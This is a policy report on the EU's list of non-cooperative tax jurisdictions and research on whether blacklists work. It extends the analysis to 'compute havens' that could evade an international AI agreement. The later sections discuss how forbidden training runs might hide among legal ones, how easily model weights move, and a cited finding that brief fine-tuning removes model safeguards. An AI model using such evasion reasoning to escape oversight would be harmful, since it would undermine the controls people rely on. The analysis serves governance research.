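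To meet the EU's standard for fair taxation, a jurisdiction must have no harmful preferential regimes, such as a special low rate for foreign-owned companies. Under a separate criterion, countries with no corporate tax must not help companies book profits there without "real economic substance", meaning staff, premises and spending in proportion to the business.

A zero tax rate is therefore acceptable if the companies do real work. This condition brings back much of the substantial-activity requirement that the OECD stopped enforcing against havens in 2001. Vanuatu got off the OECD's list in 2003 by promising to share information, but the EU now blacklists it for attracting profits without real economic activity.

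The third group consists of the OECD's minimum standards against profit shifting. Jurisdictions have the most trouble with country-by-country reporting, which requires large multinationals to tell tax authorities how much they earn and pay in tax in each country. In February 2026, Greenland, Jordan and Morocco were on the grey list because of gaps in their rules on this reporting.

### Penalties for dealing with a blacklisted jurisdiction

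Since 2021, EU members have had to apply at least one of four tax measures to blacklisted jurisdictions. The table shows their effect on the patent example from the first section, in which a company cut its total tax from $25 million to $9 million by paying $80 million to a haven subsidiary taxed at 5%.

| Measure | What the home country does | Total tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $9 million |
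| Refusing the deduction | Taxes the company as if it had not paid the $80 million | $29 million |
| Controlled foreign company rules | Taxes the parent on the subsidiary's profit, with a credit for the haven's tax | $25 million |
| Withholding tax | Takes, say, 20% of the $80 million before it leaves | $25 million |
| Limit on the dividend exemption | Taxes the subsidiary's remaining $76 million when it returns as a dividend | $28 million |

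Any one of these four measures would eliminate the saving in this example. But each has gaps, and a member state needs to adopt only one. The dividend measure costs the company nothing until the subsidiary pays a dividend, which it can put off for years. Neither that measure nor the controlled foreign company rules would have much effect if the parent company were outside the EU. Companies can also avoid all four measures by using a haven that is not on the blacklist.

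Member states also monitor and audit companies more closely if they use listed jurisdictions. Tax advisers must report certain schemes that send payments there, and large multinationals must publish separate figures for their business in each listed jurisdiction. Some EU funds cannot send money through entities in a listed jurisdiction, although they can still pay for projects there. Such a fund could help pay for a road in Vanuatu, for example, but could not route the money through an investment company registered there.

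These measures are stronger than anything the OECD imposed on havens, because they are written into law. In 2020, before the rule on tax measures took effect, Collin questioned how many of them member states would carry out.

### The blacklist of 9 October 2026

In October 2026, finance ministers cut the blacklist to eight jurisdictions and left ten on the grey list, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026). The reasons in this table come from the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2026), which covers the previous revision.

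| Jurisdiction | Reason given in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| American Samoa | No automatic exchange of account data |
| Anguilla | Fails to enforce its substance requirements |
| Guam | No automatic exchange of account data |
| Palau | Has not signed and ratified the convention on tax assistance |
| Russia | Harmful regime for international holding companies |
| Turks and Caicos Islands | Fails to enforce its substance requirements |
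| US Virgin Islands | No automatic exchange, and three harmful regimes |
| Vanuatu | Offshore structures without real economic substance |

Three of the eight listed jurisdictions are American territories and two are British. Russia is the only large economy on the list. The EU faults three jurisdictions on economic substance. In Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands, its complaint is about enforcement, so a jurisdiction can pass a law and still be listed.

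### Panama's six years on the list

Panama taxes only income earned in Panama. A multinational's subsidiary there could collect royalties from Europe, pay no Panamanian tax on them and employ nobody. The EU considered this exemption harmful and blacklisted Panama in February 2020. The exemption was still the main obstacle to Panama's removal from the list in February 2026, according to The Rio Times' *EU Keeps Panama on Tax Haven Blacklist*.

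Three months later Panama gave in and adopted Law 526, which La Prensa's *Panamá avanza hacia la salida de la lista fiscal* (2026) dates to 28 May. Under the law, companies in multinational groups must show real activity in Panama or pay tax on passive income from abroad, such as dividends, interest, royalties and capital gains. Gómez (2026), in *Panama Just Tightened the Rules on Its Famous Tax Haven Status*, calls the law a bid to leave the EU list.

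Newsroom Panama's *Panama Still Faces a Key Review in 2027* (2026) reports that advisers told companies they would need enough staff and premises, and operating costs that match their activity. They would also have to hold at least two meetings a year linked to their strategic decisions and keep the evidence for five years. Companies could outsource some of the work but not the decisions, according to the lawyer Juan Raúl Sosa Vallarino.

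A multinational with large royalties could probably meet this test fairly cheaply. If its subsidiary receives $10 million a year from a country where the payments save it 25% in tax, spending $500,000 on an office and a few managers in Panama would still leave it $2 million better off. The cost depends largely on how many people Panamanian officials consider "adequate" for a given income.

The EU removed Panama from the list on 9 October, nearly three months before the law takes effect in January 2027. It therefore relied on the text of the law, without evidence of how Panama would enforce it. An AI agreement would run a similar risk if it cleared a compute haven for passing an inspection law before any inspector had entered a data centre.

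Panama is now on the grey list because it is rated only Partially Compliant for exchange of information on request. The Global Forum has agreed to review it again, and Panama's finance ministry expects the review in the first half of 2027, according to La Prensa's *Panamá sale de la lista de paraísos fiscales de la Unión Europea* (2026). Yasmín González, a ministry official, said that Panama was about 80% compliant on accounting records and that the EU wanted a rating of "fully compliant". In fact, the Council asks for at least "largely compliant".

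President José Raúl Mulino expects delisting to bring more European investment and jobs, according to Día Día's *Panamá sale de la lista negra fiscal de la Unión Europea* (2026). Despite any harm from the listing, Panama took more than six years to pass the law.

### Vietnam's eight months

Vietnam, with about 100 million people and an ordinary corporate tax rate of 20%, is not much of a tax haven. In October 2025 the EU took it off the grey list because it had met the standard on country-by-country reporting (European Commission, 2025).

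Four months later the EU put Vietnam on the blacklist, because the Global Forum had rated it below Largely Compliant for exchange on request. The British Virgin Islands had received a similarly poor rating but went on the grey list, probably because they had promised to obtain a new review by February 2027. The only promise the Council recorded from Vietnam was to fix further problems with its country-by-country reporting.

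Vietnam then carried out reforms, and the Forum granted it a new review. That was enough for the EU to move Vietnam to the grey list in October, although its rating had not yet improved. Vietnam's foreign ministry welcomed the decision the next day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam welcomes EU decision to remove it from tax blacklist* (2026).

Vietnam moved much faster than Panama, but the EU had asked it for much less. Panama had to give up part of what made it attractive to multinationals, while Vietnam had to respond better to information requests from foreign tax authorities, a change that didn't threaten any industry there.

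### Collin's test of whether the list works

The EU claims credit for the reforms jurisdictions make before they leave its lists. But the OECD and others were pressing for many of the same reforms, so some would have happened anyway. Comparing the countries the EU reviewed with those it didn't doesn't show how much the EU contributed, because it picked the countries it thought most likely to cause trouble.

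Collin got round this with a method called regression discontinuity, which takes advantage of the cutoffs on the scoreboard. A country that ranked in the top 69% for stability is probably much like one in the top 71%, but only the first could be selected. If countries just inside the cutoffs later reformed much more than those just outside, the EU's attention is the likely reason. Collin estimated

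$$Y_i = \alpha_1 [D_i > 0] + \alpha_2 f(D_i) + \alpha_3 f(D_i)[D_i > 0] + X_i\beta + \epsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is an outcome for country *i*, such as whether it adopted a reform, and $D_i$ is its distance from the cutoffs. A country with ranks of 50, 50 and 80 misses the second and third cutoffs by 10 points each, so its distance is −20. The terms with $f(D_i)$ allow the outcome to change gradually with distance, and $X_i$ covers other differences, such as income per head. The coefficient $\alpha_1$ is the sudden jump at the cutoff that remains after accounting for these.

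Countries just inside the cutoffs were 60 to 75 percentage points more likely to be on the EU's first grey list or blacklist than those just outside. Because the EU exempted some countries inside the cutoffs, Collin also adjusted the estimates to show the effect of actually being selected.

The most reliable result concerned the Inclusive Framework, the forum in which countries commit to the OECD's standards against profit shifting and negotiate new tax rules. For countries near the cutoffs, selection raised the chance of joining by about 70 percentage points or more. Collin also compared all selected and unselected countries over time and found an average increase of 30 points, which implies that selection added about 17 members and made the forum roughly 15% larger.

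Selected countries were also at least 68 points more likely to have had a tax regime reviewed by the EU or the OECD and to have no harmful regime left. Collin counted a country as a success only if one of the two bodies had reviewed it, so an unreviewed country counted as a failure even if its tax system was harmless. The EU mostly reviewed the countries it had selected. The result is therefore good evidence of more scrutiny, but weaker evidence that countries abolished harmful regimes because of it.

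Ratings for exchange on request also improved, by up to 90 points in the main version of the analysis. The effect was much smaller and not statistically significant when Collin used only the stability cutoff. Collin found no significant effect on average for the transparency criteria or the standards against profit shifting. But these estimates use only about 40 to 80 countries. Collin calculated that the study could reliably detect only effects of at least around 50 to 65 points on those averages, so it may have missed a moderate effect of the list.

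Collin (2023), in *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting*, examined the list's effects four years after it was first published. He found only limited improvements in tax governance and no clear evidence that the list had reduced offshore wealth or profit shifting. His main explanation was that the EU had not targeted most of the jurisdictions that host this wealth and these profits.

### The havens that the EU does not list

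The EU's exemption for its own members was a common complaint from the start, according to IFC Review, an offshore finance publication. Campaigners thought the EU had ignored some of the worst offenders, while listed governments thought it had treated them arbitrarily and too harshly. Laffitte and Montagner find that blacklisted jurisdictions hold only about 1% of multinationals' foreign profits, but Tørsløv and colleagues estimated that 36% of such profits went to havens in 2015, counting EU members such as Ireland and Luxembourg as havens.

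The EU has other ways to deal with its members. They must exchange account data under EU law, and the Code of Conduct Group has reviewed their tax regimes since the late 1990s. But companies shifted a great deal of profit to Ireland on paper while the Group was reviewing it, so these measures are only a partial substitute for listing members.

The list's defenders can reply that the 1% figure doesn't show that the list has failed. If the threat of listing works, the list should contain few important havens, because those with most to lose will reform before the EU lists them. Collin's 2020 study supports this, finding that selected countries were already joining the Inclusive Framework at a higher rate in the summer of 2017, months before the EU published any names. The Code of Conduct Group also wrote to Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and Jersey, which then passed substance laws that took effect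 in January 2019.

Still, if the threat of listing were the main way the list reduced profit shifting, shifted profits should have fallen in the places that reformed to avoid it. Collin's later study found no clear sign that they did. The threat also cannot affect havens that the EU exempts from listing. It seems to have been effective at getting governments to join forums and pass laws, which hurt them much less than losing the profits would have.

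Large countries outside the EU also get gentler treatment. Türkiye has stayed on the grey list although it refuses to exchange account data with Cyprus, an EU member it does not recognise. By February 2026 the Council of the European Union had demanded this exchange in ten earlier rounds of conclusions and recorded no progress. By contrast, Guam and American Samoa, with perhaps 200,000 people between them, are on the blacklist for not exchanging such data automatically.

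The United States, to which both territories belong, has never been on either EU list, although it has stayed out of the CRS. Its legal position differs from theirs because it sends European governments limited data under its FATCA agreements, whereas the Council objects that the territories do not apply "any" automatic exchange. But Europeans who want to hide money have far more banks to choose from in Miami than in Guam.

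## What blacklisting does to small financial centres

Collin found that governments joined forums and accepted reviews in response to the EU list, but found no clear sign that the list affected where money went. The reason small governments give in to a list is therefore not obvious.

A blacklist can damage a centre's reputation, so that customers and banks avoid it. It can also trigger sanctions, such as a tax on payments to the centre. Naming a country places almost no burden on other governments, while sanctions also burden their own banks and companies. If most of a blacklist's effect comes from damage to reputation, governments can put pressure on havens with little burden on their own economies.

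In practice, it is hard to tell whether clients leave a blacklisted centre because of the stigma or because their transfers take longer. A month after the Financial Action Task Force published its money-laundering blacklist in June 2000, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit issued advisories against four of the listed jurisdictions: the Cayman Islands, the Cook Islands, Liechtenstein, and St Kitts and Nevis, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2022). The unit uses an advisory to tell American banks to look harder at transactions with a jurisdiction, without banning them. The extra checks can make those transactions slower and more expensive.

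### Why the type of client matters

Sharman thinks blacklists can work through reputation alone, although in his view the havens had prevailed by 2002. He treats a listing as a "speech act", a statement that changes something merely because somebody with authority makes it, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. Once the OECD calls a place a tax haven, investors think less of it, even if nobody imposes a penalty.

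According to Laffitte and Montagner's summary of Sharman's theory, some centres reform before they lose any business, which Sharman calls pre-emptive compliance. The Cayman Islands and Mauritius did this in the early 2000s. Others, such as St Kitts and Nevis, reform only after losing business. Centres that rely on institutional investors tend to reform early, while those that rely on individuals tend to wait.

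Suppose a fund centre earns $90 million a year from pension funds and other institutions and $10 million from people hiding money. If it agrees to share tax information, it loses the $10 million. If it refuses and is blacklisted, a third of the institutions might leave because their trustees don't want to explain the investment, costing it $30 million. It will therefore reform as soon as a listing looks likely. A private banking centre with the opposite mix would lose $90 million by reforming and about $3 million by being listed, so it will hold out until it faces something worse than a listing.

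The trade press described a similar split in 2009, when centres were rushing to sign tax information treaties. Hedgeweek's *We're all tax compliant now* acknowledged that the treaties might make a place less attractive for private wealth, but said fund centres had to get onto the OECD's white list quickly. Bermuda, which had three treaties on the day of the G20 summit, was the first to reach 12.

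Client type is only part of the explanation. *Tax havens bending to the will of soft law*, a thesis on the Cayman Islands, attributes their quick response to both the OECD and the Task Force partly to the government's capacity to write and run new rules. The Cayman Islands pre-empted only the OECD's listing, since the Task Force did list them. St Kitts and Nevis acted in 2000, the year it was listed, so it can't have been losing business for long.

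By analogy, a compute haven that rents chips to well-known companies would probably be easier to shame than one whose customers came because nobody else would host them.

### Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu after 2000

*Case Study Synthesis, Conclusions and Future Directions*, a Commonwealth study, followed three small centres through the first years of the blacklists. In two of them, Barbados and Mauritius, government revenue from offshore finance dipped in 2000 and 2001, then grew more slowly than before. The study attributes the dip mainly to blacklisting. Mauritius had stayed off the OECD's list by making an early promise, but the Financial Stability Forum, another international body, put it in the lowest of three groups in 2000. Barbados also lost 2,975 companies because of an unrelated World Trade Organization ruling, so its figures need some care.

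Vanuatu did much worse. It had 35 to 40 offshore banks before 2002 and seven in 2003. Revenue from their licences fell by 91% between 2000 and 2005, even though the government raised the annual fee from $5,000 to $8,000. Most of the banks left in the six months after Vanuatu changed its banking law, so the immediate cause was the reform that outsiders had demanded rather than the loss of reputation. A government that expects reform to drive its banks away has a good reason to accept being blacklisted instead.

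Compliance was expensive too. Mauritius employed 27 people in a new financial intelligence unit that received about 70 reports of suspicious transactions a year, fewer than three per employee. Three-quarters of its management companies, which run offshore firms for foreign clients, had to hire substantially more staff.

Officials in all three countries said the reforms had improved their country's reputation, but they could name almost no business that the better reputation had brought in. When researchers pressed this point at a workshop in Vanuatu, most of those who had claimed a gain said instead that the country had avoided the damage of a blacklisting. That is a sensible reason to reform if blacklisting does real damage.

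### Do investors leave a listed country?

Robert Kudrle used international banking statistics to compare investment into and out of tax havens before and after the OECD and the Financial Action Task Force blacklisted them. He found no substantial or consistent effect, and in some cases investment rose.

Studies of the Task Force's lists disagree. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024) recounts that the Task Force's members stopped adding names to the first list after 2002, had removed every jurisdiction by 2006 and then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund objected to it. Since 2010 the Task Force has run a new version, in which most listed countries are on a grey list and have promised to fix their laws.

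The EU Tax Observatory's *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* summarises a study by Balakina, d'Andrea and Masciandaro, who compared the growth of bank flows before and after a listing, and between listed and unlisted countries. They found no stigma effect. They also point out that a list could attract money, because people who want lax rules can use it to find countries that have them.

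Julia Morse found the opposite for the newer lists. Using quarterly data for 2010 to 2015, she estimated that a listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities by about 14%. But her calculation left out any country with missing data, such as on inflation or public debt, so it covered only ten of the 47 listed countries.

Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the analysis with all 47 listed countries and 88 that the Task Force had never listed. The fall shrank to under 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. They had to drop Morse's control variables to use the full sample, but dropping the same variables from the analysis of her ten countries hardly changed the estimate. So the 14% seems to come from which countries were in the sample. They also found no fall in foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid.

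Case-Ruchala and Nance call the lists' financial power a "rational myth" because governments reform in the expectation of financial harm, though evidence for that harm is lacking. One official told Sharman that the prospect of a listing was like "a gun to the head". One explanation for the lack of evidence is that banks have better information than a list of countries. A bank has to check its clients against many lists, which often contradict one another, and it can buy a risk profile of each client from a specialist company. Knowing that a client's country is on the grey list adds little to what the bank can learn from that profile.

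The null results deserve more weight than Morse's estimate, but they don't prove that the fear is unfounded. As with the EU list, the centres with the most to lose may have reformed early, in which case the data mostly cover countries that could withstand being listed. Listed countries have included Turkey and Nigeria, and an average across economies of that size is weak evidence of what would happen to an island that depends on offshore banking.

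Blacklisting might also influence voters. In *What do citizens in tax havens think?*, Roland, Arel-Bundock and colleagues studied whether the threat of an EU listing could change Swiss attitudes to tax reform. Laffitte and Montagner describe the effects as positive but modest.

### The effect on companies that use havens

Blacklisting can also hurt companies that use a haven. Rusina estimated that the EU's first blacklist, in December 2017, cut $56 billion from the market value of companies with subsidiaries in the listed jurisdictions.

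The study covered 13,149 listed companies, of which about 2,000 had a subsidiary in a blacklisted jurisdiction. Rusina used the previous year's share prices to predict how each company's shares would move with the market over the five trading days around the announcement, then subtracted the prediction from the actual movement. Companies with such a subsidiary did 0.56 percentage points worse than the rest, and 0.34 points worse than other companies from the same country with a similar number of foreign subsidiaries.

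The list carried almost no penalties at the time, so investors seem to have been reacting both to bad publicity and to penalties they expected later. Share prices fell more for retailers, which risk consumer boycotts, and for companies that avoided tax aggressively, which had more to fear from an audit.

But the $56 billion is a doubtful measure of pressure on tax havens. About 40% of the subsidiaries in question were in South Korea, a large industrial economy that the EU soon took off the list. The US Senate had also passed a major corporate tax bill three days before the announcement, which may itself have moved multinationals' share prices. And a fall in share prices doesn't mean that companies moved out. Laffitte and Montagner tracked French firms' ownership links to the countries on France's own blacklist, which dates from 2010. They found that exposure to listed countries fell over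 time only because France removed countries from the list, and that it didn't fall for a fixed set of countries.

In 2015 Ecuador raised the tax rate on profits from 22% to 25% for companies whose majority owners were in tax havens, mostly Panama. It could apply the higher rate because it had set up a register of company owners three years earlier.

*The three body problem* (Brounstein, Bachas and Bajaña, 2025) compares companies that had haven owners before the reform with companies that had owners in other foreign countries. The surcharge reduced haven ownership in the first group by about 12 percentage points, from a baseline of 85%. Most of the companies kept their haven owners and paid the surcharge, although Laffitte and Montagner call the result an "almost complete switch" to owners outside havens.

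The companies that switched mostly named individuals in countries that share tax information as their new owners. Some of the change went beyond better reporting of owners, because havens also became less common as intermediate links in the ownership chain, and the companies that switched reported fewer transactions with havens. Brounstein and colleagues attribute about 70% of the change to the cost of the surcharge and the rest to the possible deterrent effect of greater transparency.

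Tax payments by the affected companies rose by 17%. The higher rate alone would add almost 14% to the bill of a company that kept its haven owner and reported the same profit, so it accounts for most of the increase. Payroll and investment did not discernibly fall, which suggests the surcharge raised money with little harm to Ecuador's economy. But a three-point penalty was too small to make most owners leave.

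### Liechtenstein and Nauru on two blacklists

Liechtenstein was on both the Task Force's and the OECD's blacklists in 2000 and responded to them differently. It protested against the Task Force's listing, as Swissinfo's *Liechtenstein protests at blacklisting over money laundering* reported, but changed its laws and was off that list by June 2001. It stayed on the OECD's list until 2009.

Eggenberger (2019), in *Solving Cooperation Problems over International Taxation*, uses this contrast to explain when blacklists work. She became Liechtenstein's foreign minister later that year. She considers the stigma of the alleged conduct, the sanctions behind the list and the list's legitimacy. The Task Force accused Liechtenstein of helping money launderers and could call on its members to restrict business with the country. The OECD accused it of "harmful" tax practices, which sounds much less serious,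 and relied on persuasion.

Stigma and sanctions would both explain what happened here, so we can't tell from Liechtenstein alone which mattered more. The two bodies also asked for different things. A bank can turn away drug money and keep nearly all its customers, but sharing information with foreign tax authorities threatened the main reason many people banked in Liechtenstein. The country would probably have resisted the OECD longer even if the two lists had carried the same penalties.

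Nauru, a Pacific island state, is a better test of sanctions. It too was on both lists, and according to IFC Review's *How Credible Are Tax Haven Blacklists?*, it was slow to respond to either until the United States penalised it under the Patriot Act, partly as a warning to others. The stigma of money laundering had not been enough before then. Liechtenstein fits the same pattern, since it gave in to the OECD in 2009, when the G20 was threatening sanctions. By then, however, the LGT leak had also made its tax secrecy more embarrassing.

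Legitimacy seems to have mattered less to the countries on the lists than to the organisations that ran them. Many of the countries thought both lists unfair but gave in to the one backed by penalties. Criticism led the Task Force to suspend its first list and the OECD to narrow its demands.

### The levers compared

| Lever | Whom it pressed | Change on paper | Change in money flows | Strength of evidence |
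|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD lists, 2000–2002 | Small havens | Promises to share information | No consistent effect | Moderate |
| Task Force lists | Governments, through banks | New laundering laws, unevenly applied | Disputed, probably small on average | Moderate |
| 2009 grey list | Havens without treaties | More than 300 treaties in nine months | Deposits down 11%, mostly moved to other havens | Strong on the fall, weaker on the move |
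| Prosecution of banks | Swiss banks and their government | Client names and a treaty amendment | Some clients declared, others changed banks | Strong on concessions, thin on flows |
| FATCA | Foreign banks | Agreements with over 100 jurisdictions | Many banks closed Americans' accounts | Strong on reporting, thin on evasion |
| Peer reviews | Global Forum members | New laws and ownership records | Unknown | Thin |
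| Automatic exchange | Banks and account holders | Yearly reports on foreign accounts | Haven deposits down about a quarter | Strong, but evasion well measured only in Denmark |
| EU list | Governments outside the EU | More forum members and tax reviews | No clear effect | Fairly strong on paper changes, weak on flows |
| Ecuador's surcharge | Companies with haven owners | 12-point fall in haven ownership | Fewer haven dealings by firms that switched | Strong, but one country |

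## How a compute haven would differ from a tax haven

Vanuatu needed little more than a regulation to open its offshore banking business in 1970. It could not start training large AI systems as easily, because that takes thousands of imported chips and more electricity than the whole country uses. The need for this hardware makes evasion slower and easier to see than in banking. But an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous AI system may have to stop every attempt to build one, and no tax campaign has come close to stopping every evader.

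### What moves, and how fast

A depositor can move money from Zurich to Singapore in days, and a company can move its patents by signing a contract. Building a data centre takes much longer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest of the ten countries it compares, and 42 months in Germany. So if all but one of the compute havens joined an agreement, the remaining one could not quickly take over most of their business.

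A developer can move much faster if the chips are already in the haven. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that users of AI chips can "dial in remotely" from another country. How fast a developer can escape therefore depends on how much spare capacity the haven has.

How much hardware a compute haven needs depends partly on what the developer wants to do there. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, which spend months adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model for many users also takes many chips, but they can be older and spread over several sites. Storing a copy of the weights takes almost no hardware.

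Of everything in AI, stored weights are the most like hidden money because they are easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Weights are harder to recover than money, though, because they can be copied to a second haven while the original stays in the first.

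The weights do nothing until somebody runs them, but running one copy doesn't take a data centre. Nvidia's GB300 chip has 278 gigabytes of usable memory and draws about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Compressed to one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model would take up less than half the memory of eight of these chips, which together would draw about 17 kilowatts. An ordinary office building can supply that much power.

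Anyone who holds a model's weights can also alter the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites findings that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. An agreement that controls only large training runs would not cover such small ones.

### What the host must import

The number of chips a training run needs is

$$N = \frac{C}{r \times t}$$

where *C* is the number of operations in the run, *r* is how many useful operations a chip performs each second and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a US executive order of 2023 required developers to report to the government. Nvidia's H100, launched around that time, delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of its maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so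 a developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs some 29,000 chips and roughly 40 megawatts.

Chips have become faster and training runs larger since then. At the same 40%, a GB300 delivers about 10^15 useful operations a second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Another year at that rate would bring a run to 2.5 × 10^27 operations, though companies rarely publish the real figures.

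| Training run | Chip | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | H100 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^26 operations | GB300 | 11,600 | 25 MW |
| 2.5 × 10^27 operations | GB300 | 289,000 | 610 MW |

Few of the classic tax havens could host even the 25-megawatt run on their existing grids. Vanuatu uses about 10 megawatts on average. Demand in the Cayman Islands peaks somewhat above 100 megawatts, so they might manage the run with extra generators. Iceland already supplies aluminium smelters and uses more than 2,000 megawatts on average. It could host the 25-megawatt run easily, but the 610-megawatt run would use more than a quarter of its electricity. Singapore and the Emirates have grids large enough for either run.

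A developer willing to spread the run of 10^26 operations over a year would need only about 3,200 GB300 chips and 7 megawatts. That is still a lot of power for Vanuatu, but many small states could supply it.

The most ambitious plans are in richer and larger countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5,000 megawatts in the Emirates and 3,500 in Saudi Arabia, though it warns that such plans are less likely to be completed than those in the United States or Europe.

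Almost everything in these data centres comes from abroad, including the chips, so the countries that supply them have some leverage over the host. A low tax rate also does less to attract data centres than to attract paper profits. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, while losing the usual state tax incentives costs $338 million. A country that offers quick permits and a power connection can therefore attract AI companies for ordinary commercial reasons, whatever its AI rules are.

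### Where the chips are and who owns them

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the "cloud regions", or clusters of data centres, that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered to the public in October 2023. The regions were in 39 countries, 30 of which had the Nvidia chips most used for AI. Of those 30, 17 had chips suited to training models, and 13 had only older chips, better suited to running finished models. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips.

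The results barely overlap with the OECD's 2000 list of 35 tax havens. Bahrain was the only one on the list with a cloud region, and it offered none of these chips. Training chips were available in larger financial centres, namely Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and Hong Kong.

The Oxford count treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands, and it omits companies' private clusters. Epoch AI's *AI chips* provides newer estimates that weight chips by computing power and use customs records. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% for all other countries combined.

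Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

American companies also run much of the compute in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing power. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the investment. These shares are only a first estimate, since the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, and China publishes little about its own.

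International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, so an American company's data centre in a compute haven may be subject to American law as well as the host's. But this helps an AI agreement only if the United States joins it. If the United States stayed out, most of the world's AI compute would be outside the agreement, and a haven in the Gulf or the Caribbean would be a minor concern by comparison.

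### What outsiders can see

A large AI data centre is harder to hide than a bank account. It needs rows of cooling units, a substation and usually planning permits, so outsiders can often find it without the host country's help.

Epoch AI does this with satellite images, permits and company announcements. When it doesn't know what chips a site has, it can estimate its power capacity from the visible cooling equipment. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably has between about 70 and 140.

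*AI data centers* estimates that Epoch AI's database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Governments have better satellites and can demand records, so they could presumably find more. But sites under 100 megawatts are harder to spot. The 610-megawatt run in the table would be difficult to hide, while the 25-megawatt run could fit in an ordinary-looking building.

Seeing a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If a developer could use all of it at once, a run of 10^26 operations would take about two days. A haven with a large, legal data centre could fit a forbidden run in between permitted ones, and satellite images would not show it.

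### Who the clients are

Tax havens have served millions of account holders, many of whom needed secrecy because they were breaking the law. A haven for the largest training runs would have only a handful of possible clients, all well known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five top developers. Each has staff, investors and customers in countries that could punish it, so it would struggle to train a forbidden system abroad and sell it at home.

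However, most AI compute probably goes to customers other than these developers, according to Epoch AI. A compute haven could earn a steady income from banks, film studios and start-ups that don't need secrecy, and a client that did want it would be one account among thousands.

Some Chinese companies already use offshore computing without concealing it. American export controls restrict which chips can go to China, but they generally let Chinese customers rent the same chips in other countries, as Epoch AI notes in its work on chip smuggling. A Chinese firm that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre may therefore avoid the effect of the controls without breaking them. In that respect it is more like the multinational that holds patents in a tax haven than the surgeon who hides an account there.

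### Data embassies

Some governments host computers for other countries. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the building without permission, much as they may not enter an embassy. Estonia calls it a "data embassy" and uses it so that its government can keep working if an invasion or cyberattack disables its computers at home, not to hide records from anyone entitled to see them.

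Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which it published for comment in April 2025. The draft describes three arrangements:

- a "private hub", which a foreign government uses for its own data and services under its own law
- an "extended hub", which a company operates under the law of a foreign country that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia
- a "virtual hub", where a Saudi provider stores customers' data under the law of a designated foreign country

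The draft would let Saudi Arabia sell computing to countries that don't want their data under Saudi law. That is a legitimate aim, and the arrangement could even make evasion harder. A French company that trained a model in an extended hub under French law would still be bound by its home country's rules.

The same arrangement could also weaken an AI agreement. If Saudi Arabia joined one and promised inspections, but a country outside the agreement ran a private hub there, Saudi inspectors might have no right to enter, and the other government would not have promised any inspections. Each government could truthfully say the other was responsible for the hub. Chains of companies in several countries created similar confusion in tax havens, but with a hub, both governments would know where the building was. An agreement could avoid the problem by requiring members to keep a right of inspection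 in any hub they host.

### How much leakage the rules can bear

Partial success against tax havens is still worthwhile. Automatic information exchange cut Danes' hidden wealth by about 70%, and the revenue from those who complied was just as useful even though others continued to evade.

Like tax rules, some AI rules are useful even when only some people comply. If a law requires developers to pay authors for training data, 70% compliance means that many authors get paid. Partial compliance also helps with rules on privacy, labelling or routine safety tests. But a single violation might defeat the purpose of an agreement to prevent a system that could cause a catastrophe.

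Suppose *n* developers try to build such a system secretly and each has a chance *q* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If enforcement has a 70% chance of stopping each of ten attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 97%. Even if it has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the risk is still about 10%. To keep that risk below 5%, enforcement could miss only about one attempt in 200, which is a better record than tax authorities achieve.

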